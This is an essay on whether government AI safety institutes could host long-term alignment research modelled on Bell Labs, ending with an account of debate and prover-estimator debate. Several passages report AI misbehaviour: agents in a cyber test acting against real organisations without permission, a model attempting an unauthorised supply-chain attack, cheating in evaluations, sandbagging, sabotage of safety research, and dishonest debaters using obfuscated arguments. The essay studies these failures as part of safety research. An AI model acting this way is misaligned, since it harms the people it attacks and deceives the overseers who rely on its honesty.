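# Government AI safety institutes as homes for long-term fundamental research on AI alignment

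## Bell Labs and the proposal to copy it in public institutes

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. The companies that build advanced AI do much of the work on it, and university groups do some. Since 2023, several governments have also set up institutes that test AI models and, in a few cases, study alignment themselves. One proposal is for these institutes to take on the slow, basic part of the problem and to model themselves on Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly from 1925 to 1984. Bell Labs is generally remembered for giving scientists decades of steady funding, colleagues from other disciplines and a practical goal.

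Much alignment work is fast. A developer whose chatbot gives bad medical advice can collect examples, retrain the model and check the result within weeks. Developers usually have people or other models score a system's answers, then adjust the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. But suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a new program to control an electricity grid, and it writes half a million lines. No reviewer can read it all. A program that looks correct but has a hidden fault will score as well as a sound one, so further training will reinforce whatever makes the program look correct.

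A second AI system could search the program for faults, but it learned from the same kind of scoring, so its reports need checking too. This raises the question of when a weak judge can reach the right answer with help from stronger advisers it has no reason to trust. Answering it takes experiments as well as mathematics, since a theorem about ideal advisers may not hold for trained neural networks. Ordinary product testing will not settle it, because testers can only grade answers they are able to check. Problems like this may need years of basic research, though nobody knows how many, and a theory could arrive too late for the systems it is needed for.

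### Fundamental research with a mission

Mission-directed fundamental research seeks basic understanding that its sponsors need to reach a stated practical goal. A mathematician who studies untrustworthy advisers because the problem is beautiful is doing curiosity-driven science, and may switch to a more beautiful problem next year. An engineer who has until March to cut a chatbot's error rate is doing product development, and will use any trick that works, whether or not anyone understands it. A mission-directed researcher might prove the same theorem as the mathematician, but would choose it because it serves the practical goal, and someone would be waiting for the result.

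Mervin Kelly, who became director of research at Bell Labs in 1936 and was its president from 1951 to 1959, liked to use the Nike anti-aircraft missile to illustrate the value of finishing research before starting development. *Mervin Joe Kelly*, a memoir by a colleague (Pierce, 1975), quotes his account. A planning study found that existing knowledge was enough for the whole system except for one area of radar. Bell Labs assigned researchers to that gap and started the missile project only after they had closed it. Kelly said he knew of other large military projects that had lost time by running research and development together, probably in an attempt to save time. The comparison with alignment is loose, because alignment researchers often cannot identify the knowledge they lack as exactly as the Nike planners could.

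Choosing the problem is therefore a large part of the job. James Fisk, a later president of Bell Labs, estimated that of a thousand scientific problems, about a hundred would be interesting and only one or two would be rewarding to both science and the company. Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, describes the resulting freedom as a long leash inside a narrow fence. He quotes John Pierce, who wrote the Kelly memoir, more than any other researcher. When Pierce arrived, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he thought was "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found his problems by talking to people who needed better tubes.

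### How Bell Labs worked

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed a group of firms known as the Bell System. The California Public Utilities Commission (1979) counted 23 operating telephone companies in the group, which served all or part of every state except Hawaii and Alaska. AT&T wholly owned all but four of them. It also owned Western Electric, which made the equipment. The two companies jointly owned Bell Labs, in equal shares according to the American Institute of Physics.

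The money for research ultimately came from telephone bills. Early in the twentieth century, AT&T decided to centralise research and some other services, and it recovered the cost from its operating companies through agreements called license contracts. According to Mercure, a judge in a later case involving one of these companies, they received in return rights to AT&T's patents and to the research and systems engineering at Bell Labs. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes the charge as a tax on the service revenues of most of the operating companies. State regulators approved it, and it supported research for almost six decades. This revenue did not depend on the results of one year's experiments.

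By every estimate here, Bell Labs mainly designed telephone equipment, and research was a small part of its work. *Memories* (Noll 2015), by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, puts about 6 per cent of the staff in the formal Research Area, or roughly 850 of the just over 14,000 employees in 1965. Gilliam puts basic researchers at 7 to 18 per cent of staff, depending on the year and on which manager was counting. AT&T paid for the Research Area, while Western Electric paid for most of the development. In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent about 2.8 per cent of its revenue on research and development. Research took about 12 per cent of the laboratory's budget, which works out at some 0.3 per cent of the Bell System's revenue.

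Funding at Bell Labs was not automatic either. Pierce reports that Kelly twice handed AT&T's president his resignation because important work lacked funds, and both times he got the money. Departments had annual budgets, and approval to buy equipment lapsed at the end of the year. Noll recalls that suppliers sometimes shipped empty boxes, with management's tacit approval, so that a department would not lose its allowance. Researchers could, however, count on the laboratory being there the next year with much the same purpose.

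In a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London, Kelly divided Bell Labs' technical work into three areas. Research and fundamental development was meant to build up new knowledge and had no timetable. Kelly called it the "non-scheduled area of work", a phrase the essay *Rebel Labs* quotes from the lecture. Systems engineering decided which new telephone systems were worth building, what they should cost and what their broad plan should be. Specific development then designed those systems on a tight schedule.

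Systems engineers made up about 10 per cent of the technical staff, at times as many as the basic researchers. Kelly drew them from research, development and telephone operations. They knew which parts of the network wore out, what repairs cost and where a technical problem was holding up service, and they told people who might be able to solve these problems. Gilliam gives cable sheathing as an example of the dull problems they were there to find. Bell chemists developed a plastic to replace the existing material, and one executive liked to point out that the savings exceeded the laboratory's research budget for the decade.

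Bell Labs mixed disciplines deliberately. Jon Gertner's newspaper article *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026), as excerpted by the news site Slashdot, traces the policy to the Second World War, which persuaded Kelly that post-war electronics would be too complex for physicists alone. Kelly wanted chemists, materials scientists and circuit experts beside them, and sometimes picked the teams himself. The theorist John Bardeen had his office inside the laboratory of the experimentalist Walter Brattain, according to Physics Today's review of *The Idea Factory* (2012), Gertner's history of Bell Labs.

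Some of the best-known details about Bell Labs are doubtful. Gertner's 2012 essay *Bell Labs* credits Kelly with helping to design a building whose hallways were so long that nobody could walk them without meeting colleagues and their problems, but Noll, who worked there, calls it a myth that anyone designed the corridors for that purpose. Other practices sound more useful to copy. Gilliam writes that basic researchers could not refuse requests for help from the applied staff, and Noll describes rotations in which technical staff spent a few months at a telephone company watching the daily work. Kelly also insisted on keeping basic research in its own unit, or at most next to closely related applied research. The research groups mixed disciplines but were organisationally separate from scheduled development.

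Researchers did not write long grant proposals, since they only had to convince a department head. But they were ranked against their colleagues every year, and managers ended work that was making no progress, including a study of intelligence in pigeons. Managers also set much of the research direction through hiring, by choosing people whose doctoral work already matched the laboratory's interests.

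### The break-up of 1984

An antitrust case that the US government brought in 1974 ended the arrangement. The Bell System dissolved on 1 January 1984, and its local telephone companies, whose charges had paid for the research, passed to seven independent regional firms. Bell Labs had more than 25,000 staff in 1982, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, a report from the time of the split. About 4,000 of them moved to American Bell, a new AT&T business, and another 3,000 were due to join a central organisation for the regional companies. Most of the rest stayed with a renamed AT&T Bell Laboratories.

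Research did not collapse at once. Noll studied the effects for the National Science Foundation a few years later and concluded that funding and staffing for research and development had held up well, though he worried about the future. Pierce was more pessimistic, arguing in a 1986 letter and essay that Noll quotes that manufacturing was a far less stable source of income than an essential service, and that the laboratory had lost its national mission and had nothing to replace it. Events over the next decade supported his view. A second split in 1996 gave the Bell Labs name to Lucent, an equipment maker that could not afford fundamental research on the old scale, and good scientists left, often for universities. Lucent's managers took pride in commercial results. By mid-1998, a group that commercialised research had funded nine start-ups, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs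 Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*.

### Four conditions, one case

Four conditions stand out from this history. Bell Labs had steady long-term funding, so researchers could begin work that would not produce results within a budget cycle. Its theorists and engineers worked on the same problems together every day. It was also sheltered from short-term commercial demands, which funding alone does not guarantee, because a rich sponsor can still insist on something for the next product launch. Finally, its researchers could measure the real telephone network, try things on it and hear from the people who ran it.

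It is hard to shelter researchers from operations while keeping them in contact with it. People who run a working system always have urgent requests, and a researcher who answers all of them has no time for research. Bell Labs dealt with this by keeping research in a separate unit and using systems engineers as go-betweens. Pierce thought that removing the contact altogether would also be a mistake. In an interview that Gilliam quotes, he called a research institute without ties to teaching, manufacturing or operations "a terribly sterile idea", and pointed to the Soviet Union, where he saw plenty of good activity that never led to anything. He was giving an opinion and had no data, but if he was right, public money and freedom are not enough.

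A more basic problem is that Bell Labs is a single case, studied because it succeeded. Noll lists twelve Nobel Prizes connected to Bell Labs, some for research that began or finished elsewhere. A laboratory that had the same four conditions but produced little would not have had so many histories written about it. Gilliam mentions that General Electric and DuPont had staff who did much the same job as the systems engineers. Those examples help a little, but people study those laboratories because they succeeded too.

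Bell Labs' success has other explanations too. Noll puts the quality of its people first. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* traces some of the early ones to the physicist Robert Millikan at Chicago, whose students included Kelly and the laboratory's first president, Frank Jewett. Gertner says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner* that there was then no Silicon Valley to draw the best engineers away. The Browser's *Recreating Feet* summarises a 2024 essay by Brian Potter, which argues that wartime discoveries and a vertically integrated monopoly fuelled the laboratory, and that the world it thrived in no longer exists.

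Pierce, despite his admiration, thought Kelly's structure depended on good leadership. Under weak managers, he thought, research drifts away from the organisation's purpose and everyone else learns to ignore it. Noll's career offers a rough test of this. He left Bell Labs for a government post in Washington in 1971 and found the place worse when he returned two years later. The monopoly was intact and still funded the labs, but Pierce had gone and William Baker no longer ran research. This is one man's impression, but it is one of the few before-and-after comparisons available in which the funding arrangement stayed the same.

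Protection from the market had drawbacks. Bell Labs did almost no consumer research before spending over $500 million developing the Picturephone, a video telephone that customers did not want. Researchers also remained exposed to pressure from the laboratory's owner. When Noll calculated during the antitrust case in the 1970s that home telephone users were subsidising businesses, his superiors told him to leave the laboratory. The history supports the claim that the four conditions helped, but it cannot show how much each contributed, or that they would work again with different people at a different time.

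### The argument for public institutes

The case for putting long-term alignment research in public institutes can now go into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some alignment problems need mission-directed fundamental research.
2. Steady long-term money, mixed teams, shelter from short-term commercial demands and contact with the working system produce such research.
3. AI companies and universities do not supply all four conditions.
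4. Public bodies can supply them.
5. So public bodies are a good home for this research.

The grid example gives some reason to accept premise 1, though the worry about time still applies. Premise 2 would be easier to defend if it said "help to produce" instead of "produce".

Premise 3 has decent support, more of it from the history of industrial research than from AI. Gertner said in a radio interview (WRVO, 2012) that companies find it increasingly hard to justify risky basic science with no assured payoff. *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) similarly argues that AT&T could give research away because it was a monopoly, and that even today's dominant firms face too much pressure on profits to do so. AI companies have contact with the working system, since they own most frontier models (the most capable models of their day), and they can put theorists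 next to engineers. But it is unclear whether research with no product in view would survive a bad year or a rival's launch.

Universities offer nearly the reverse. Professors have more protection from outside pressure than anyone at Bell Labs had, but much of their funding comes from competitive individual grants, and few departments can build a frontier model or study the internals of one. After leaving Bell Labs for the California Institute of Technology, Pierce complained that nobody could tell a professor what to do, but nobody cared in any deep sense what he was doing either.

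Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject premise 4, the one under test here, and Tsao comes close to doing so. His memo proposes about ten new laboratories inside companies, each with a budget of perhaps $120 million a year. Federal agencies or philanthropies would pay $100 million of that and the host company $20 million. After about ten years, the funders would renew only the best seven or eight. The public would pay for most of the research, but a company would house it because the company has the practical problems. Funding research publicly and employing the researchers publicly are separate choices, and the argument for institutes has to justify both.

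The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of the three candidates that matter most. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before release and do research in several areas, including alignment.

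The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI evaluates AI models and works with developers on measurement and voluntary standards.

The national laboratories are large government-owned research sites. In the US, contractors usually run them with staff who are not civil servants. One of them, Sandia, has a direct link to the Bell System, because a Western Electric subsidiary used to run it and Kelly sat on that subsidiary's board from 1952 to 1958.

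Kelly was also involved in an early dispute over how much protection a government laboratory can offer. The Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, had tested a commercial battery additive and found that it did not work. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, moved to dismiss the Bureau's director, Allen Astin. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, called the White House and then went to see Weeks with Kelly, who sat on the Bureau's advisory committee. Weeks objected that reversing himself would be political suicide, but he reappointed Astin. Pierce tells the story to show Kelly's force of character, and it also shows that after an honest test, Astin's job depended on the intervention of two eminent outsiders.

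## What the government institutes are set up to do

The Bureau of Standards tested a battery additive in 1953 because testing products was part of its job. The AI institutes also test products, and they describe much of that testing as research. To copy Bell Labs, they would also have to do long-term fundamental research, which their remits may not cover.

### Testing, measurement and alignment

Research at these institutes can mean testing a particular model, improving the science of measurement, or solving open alignment problems. UK AISI does all three. In spring 2026 it tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyber attacks. According to the AI Security Institute's index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Officials and companies can act on such a result immediately,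 but it applies only to GPT-5.5, and the next model needs a new test.

Measurement research applies more widely. Standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent may use on each task. When the institute's researchers raised the limits, the agents' measured ability changed, and so did the apparent speed of progress across the field. Anyone who tests agents can use this finding to get more accurate scores, though it does not make the models safer.

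In one open alignment problem, two AI advisers argue in front of a human judge, and the dishonest one convinces the judge with an argument so complicated that the honest one cannot find the flaw. UK AISI's alignment team has looked for rules of debate that would prevent this. A solution might take years to find, and it could help with models that nobody has built yet.

A team's name does not always show what kind of work it does. UK AISI has an alignment red team, which tries to provoke bad behaviour in models, and in April 2026 the institute described how it tests whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. Those tests are about alignment, but their immediate result is a finding about particular models.

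### The UK institute's research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out its priorities in May 2025 in *Our Research Agenda*, which divides the work into "risks" and "solutions". Six of the risk areas cover specific dangers: cyber attacks, the misuse of science, other crime, AI systems that escape human control, disruption to society, and manipulation of people. Two more cover measurement. One group checks the statistics behind test results, and another tries to get each model to perform as well as possible so that testers do not underestimate its abilities.

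Research on solutions falls into three areas. Safeguards are meant to stop people misusing a model, for example by making it refuse dangerous requests. Control is meant to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Alignment is meant to produce models that do not try to cause harm.

UK AISI's alignment agenda is fundamental research. It draws on complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and its first goal is to keep AI systems honest as they become more capable than people. The team starts by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. It then looks for steps that lack evidence and turns them into research problems, a job similar to that of the systems engineers at Bell Labs. UK AISI's stated remit therefore includes mission-directed fundamental research.

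But this is not the institute's main purpose. It says it was set up to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It also says its research should have an effect in three main ways: by informing policymakers in Britain and abroad, by turning findings into international standards and protocols, and by working with AI companies as an independent technical partner. A new theorem about debate could reach a company in the last of these ways, but all three favour results that someone can use soon.

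The AI Security Institute also lists its criteria for choosing research areas. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make worse, and solutions that are "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". Testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon easily meets the last criterion, since the testers may need secret information. A mathematician working on debate needs no security clearance, so employing that person in government needs a different justification.

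Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until he left in 2026, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he could do things there that he could not do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He mentioned being close to national security and policy, and added that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. These are good reasons to have an institute, but they do not help with theoretical work such as proving theorems.

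A better reason for a government institute to work on alignment theory may be that others neglect it. Irving says the companies do hardly any, because experiments have worked so well for them that they find it hard to do anything else. If nobody else will fund theory, a public body may be the best home for it by default. That argument is weaker now than in 2025, because Irving left to help found Resolution (first called Sequent), a non-profit that plans to do alignment theory on a large scale.

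### How many people work on alignment

Published information allows only a rough guess at the size of the alignment effort. Alignment is one of eleven areas in the 2025 agenda, so it would have about 9 per cent of the technical staff if all the areas were the same size. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's jobs page listed eight openings, including one in its alignment department and one in the alignment red team. Alignment therefore accounted for 12.5 per cent of the openings, or 25 per cent if the red team is included.

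Neither method is good. The areas are almost certainly not the same size, and vacancies show where an institute wants more people, which may be where it has fewest. Half of the eight listings were general invitations to express interest. The alignment department's opening was for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them, which may not be theoretical. A reasonable guess is that about a tenth of the technical staff work on solving alignment problems, but the true figure could easily be half or double that. That share probably fell when Irving and several members of the alignment team left for Resolution.

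Most of the about 40 posts the institute published between February and October 2026 were about tests, tools for testing, or partnerships. The post most directly about basic alignment research announced grants to people outside the institute. The posts probably underrepresent theory, because researchers tend to publish it in papers, but testing is clearly the institute's larger activity.

### CAISI's narrower remit

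CAISI, the US body, exists to do evaluation and standards work. In July 2026, for example, it and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed models from US companies. A statistician at CAISI could reasonably spend a year on how to calculate the uncertainty in a test score, but someone who wanted to spend five years on the debate problem would have trouble explaining how that work served a standard or an evaluation.

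Some measurement problems are also alignment problems. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this. A reliable method would improve tests and help researchers understand whether models are honest. A standards body could do this kind of fundamental work within its existing remit, but it would find it harder to justify the rest of UK AISI's alignment agenda. The argument for housing long-term alignment research in public institutes therefore applies mostly to UK AISI, unless the US government gives CAISI a broader remit.

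### The Alignment Project

UK AISI has also funded outside alignment research. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private funders for start-ups working on alignment. Applicants could propose ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or ways to design systems that don't attempt them.

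Seven advisers guide the project. Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are computer scientists at universities. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Marcelo Mattar is a psychologist at New York University.

Demand far exceeded the money available. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. At one point Irving wrote on social media that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short.

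New contributors then added £12 million. In February 2026 UK AISI announced the first 60 grants and a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

OpenAI gave the fund £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support it, and this corporate backing bears on the fund's independence from the companies. The public contributors include UK AISI, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The other backers are the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

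The AI Security Institute describes three of the projects in some detail, and all three look like basic research with a practical goal:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what happens when designers make a system forget things on purpose.
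- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how a model's training settles on one solution out of many. Their method should settle on solutions with known probabilities, and they will test whether this makes it possible to steer training towards safer models.

The fund has not run a second round on the same lines. In February the UK government promised one for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and UK AISI made the same promise. The institute now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. Two of the people most involved, Irving and Alex Holness-Tofts, had left for Resolution, and their departure may have made another round harder to run.

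### Whether grants can replace a laboratory

Grants can reach people a government institute is unlikely to hire. A Yale economist probably won't become a British civil servant, but may well spend part of a year on a good problem if someone pays for the time. A fund can also back 60 ideas at once, which makes sense when nobody knows which will work. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it contributed because it wants outsiders to pursue ideas that the large AI companies might not.

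The Alignment Project keeps in closer touch with its researchers than most grant schemes do. UK AISI can assign one of its alignment experts to discuss a project as it develops, which partly addresses Pierce's complaint about the indifference he met at Caltech.

Grants are worse at providing the other conditions that Bell Labs had. A single round with a ceiling of £1 million is not steady funding. The grantees work in different places and mostly with people from their own field, so a theorist at one university will not hear about a failed experiment at another in everyday conversation. Resolution's founders, who include people from the team that ran the fund, argue that this separation matters a great deal when time is short, because groups that exchange ideas every six months will have very few chances to learn from one another if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Their solution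 is to put theorists and engineers in one organisation, with a large office in Berkeley.

They were raising money for that organisation when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress the benefits of size. Their choice to build a laboratory after running a grant fund is still telling. They have also found the money for it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant with a guaranteed base of $108 million, only a small part of which is to be passed on to others. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, so the base grant to one new organisation is about three times what the fund had for 60 projects.

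A grant fund also needs in-house researchers. Someone had to read 800 proposals and judge, for example, which work in complexity theory was promising, and UK AISI's alignment team did much of that reading. Grants can therefore add to in-house research, but they are a poor replacement for it. The experts who choose and advise the projects need to do their own research to stay expert, and reviewing proposals takes time away from that research.

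### Whether urgent tests crowd out slow research

Research and testing compete for time in the same way. Pre-deployment testing is done before a developer releases a model, and the testers have to work around the release date the developer chooses. Many of the skills overlap, since an engineer who can build an experiment on debate can also build a test for hacking. A manager who is two engineers short in the week before a release can borrow them from a five-year project, and the project will hardly suffer that month. But more releases will soon follow, and each time the manager will have the same good reason to borrow them again.

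UK AISI has a lot of urgent work. In spring 2026 it published evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Later that year, during a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute had to report the incident, tighten the security of its tests and investigate what went wrong.

None of this proves that testing has displaced alignment research. Proving that would take staffing records showing that researchers moved from alignment to testing, or that theory projects stalled whenever a company released a model. Irving said he left for family reasons, and he spoke warmly of the institute to 80,000 Hours.

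The pressure to do urgent work also exists outside government. Resolution's founders say it is hard to resist inside AI companies, and they worry about it in their own organisation, even though it has no duty to test anything. Bell Labs kept research in a separate unit for much the same reason. UK AISI's separate alignment team gives some protection, but how much depends on whether its members can turn down requests for help.

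A defender of the institutes can reply that testing helps research by supplying problems to study, as the telephone network did for Bell Labs. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. The incident with real organisations also led to research. The institute examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain, and in a separate evaluation it found that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A theorist who had never seen a model misbehave in a test might not have thought to study these behaviours.

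The reply is right about today's models, but the hardest alignment problems concern systems that testers cannot yet examine. Irving says that when current models argue with each other, their reasoning breaks down after a few turns. Testing them will therefore reveal little about how two very capable systems would argue for hours. Researchers at OpenAI discovered the problem of the unanswerable argument by having people debate physics questions, not through a release test. An alignment team should therefore hear regularly from the testers, as Bell's researchers heard from the systems engineers, but it also needs time for problems that testing has not revealed.

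Some outside observers want the institute to do less testing and more research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the way it works now depends on companies choosing to share their models early, which it can no longer take for granted. They want it to deepen its role as a research hub, partly because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers and other countries may trust it more. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, and they do not want it to become a research funder.

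They give little weight to what grants can do, such as paying for the work of people who would never join the institute, but the 800 applications support their warning about staff time. Their first proposal would also take a lot of staff time. They want UK AISI to support a British industry of private AI testing firms by developing shared tools and helping to set requirements for government buyers. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate.

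Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest working with ARIA on AI verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Both could be useful and suit a government body well, but this research is not mainly alignment theory. An institute could follow their advice, cut back its testing, and still have nobody working on how a person can judge an argument that is too complicated to check.

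## Theorists and engineers in one team: the UK institute's alignment research

Working inside a government department, UK AISI's alignment team tried to combine mathematics with experiments on real models between its May 2025 agenda and June 2026, when Clark (2026) reported the departures for Resolution in *Import AI 461*. The team's record is the most direct evidence on whether a public body can run the kind of mixed research that Bell Labs did.

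### From a safety case to a research problem

In a finished safety case, evidence supports every step of the argument that a system is safe. The alignment team writes sketches of safety cases that still have gaps, and tries to turn each gap into a question precise enough to answer with a proof or test with an experiment.

The AI Security Institute's agenda concentrates on sketches about honesty. A deceptive system could hide the facts that people need in order to judge it, while an honest one could help with the rest of alignment research without anyone having to fear sabotage. (An honest AI researcher could still be wrong, as the agenda concedes.) Suppose the claim at the top is that an AI research assistant answers honestly. It rests on at least four others:

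- Honest answers earn the highest score in training, even when the people doing the scoring could not have answered the question. This is a problem for complexity theorists and game theorists.
- Training finds the high-scoring behaviour. A model that never happens to try honesty cannot learn that honesty pays, so learning theorists look for ways to guarantee enough exploration.
- The model stays honest when users ask it things unlike anything in its training. Developers could keep training it during use, but this secures honesty only on average.
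- A single dishonest answer does little harm. Some uses allow for this, for instance by averaging over many answers, and others do not.

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving published a sketch of this type in 2025, with debate as the scoring method.

Splitting the argument into parts lets different specialists work at the same time. For example, one of the team's problems is to find the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. Researchers who study the internals of models can work on this without having to explain a whole neural network, while those who design scoring methods can continue as if it were already solved.

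UK AISI's alignment team wants proofs called asymptotic guarantees, which show that if training has settled down, the resulting model has some property, such as honesty. Such a proof doesn't need to predict the course of training, just as one can prove that a marble in a smooth bowl ends up at the bottom without predicting its path. The guarantee doesn't apply if training fails to settle, so experimenters have to supply reasons to think that it does. The team expects to combine its proofs with tests of models' behaviour and internals.

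Nobody has such a guarantee for a modern AI system. Resolution's founders say that guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that they do not plan to prove one for neural networks. They hope to prove results about idealised training and then make real training as close to that ideal as they can.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example in which one system defends a program it wrote and a second system attacks it. The example also fits the half-million-line program for an electricity grid.

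The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a standard library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The author quotes the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the grid's computers run another version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the program.

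The 2018 paper proves that this narrowing-down lets a judge with modest computing power settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation takes far too long for anyone to follow. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the false step.

Real debaters can't always find the flaw in a false argument, as the physics debates at OpenAI showed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, who ran the debates, kept finding strategies that let a dishonest debater win and changing the rules to block those strategies, until she found one she could not fix. The dishonest debater could make an argument too complicated to refute, which researchers call an obfuscated argument, and then reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to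 it. Sometimes the dishonest debater did not know where the flaw was either.

A dishonest debater might make an argument with 100 plausible steps, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because another method gives a different answer, but neither the honest debater nor the judge can find the false step. The honest debater can only challenge a step at random, and 99 times out of 100 that step is sound and the dishonest debater wins. If each step breaks down into 100 smaller ones, the chance of finding the fault falls to 1 in 10,000. A model trained on the results of such debates would learn to write arguments like this.

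Prime numbers provide a real example. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be far too hard to find. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim, range by range, that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run the quick test, so they know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which.

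### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed which system has to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, one system (Alice) breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the other (Bob) only estimates how likely each one is to be true, without attacking any of them. Alice then has to pick a claim where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can check. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to its size, and Bob loses the same number.

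Bob can defeat the 100-step argument without finding its flaw. He replies that exactly one step is false and that he has no idea which. He can then consistently say that each step is 99 per cent likely to be true and that the whole argument has no chance of being right. If Alice picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low, she gains 0.01 of a point if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She also misses the reward that the rules give her at the start for an answer that agrees with Bob's first estimate.

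Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this game:

- An honest Alice can expect a positive payoff against any Bob, provided that she can answer all the smaller claims herself and that her way of breaking up the problem is stable.
- For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average winnings down, and who needs only moderately more computing power than she has.

So if training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob makes his best reply, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly.

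An argument is stable with factor ρ if, when the answer to each smaller claim changes with a probability of at most ε, the main conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Say two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps, one false step overturns the conclusion. This can happen every time even if each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being the false one, so ρ is 100.

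A high ρ is a problem for an honest Alice with a correct 100-step proof. A dishonest Bob can still say that one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which, and whichever step she challenges, she gains only 0.01. A correct proof and a false one produce almost the same scores, and the protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they consider rejecting a correct proof safer than accepting a false one. They suggest debaters could put mathematical claims into Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and keep debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

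The theorem has other limits. Its proof constructs Bob using the correct answers at every stage, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to make him. Training would have to produce him. The bound on his computing power also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two claims, about a billion for ten, and a 91-digit number for 100, so Alice has to break problems into a few pieces at a time.

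The result also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the person at the end judges correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two problems as unsolved, systematic human error and the danger that debaters will hide information in the smaller claims.

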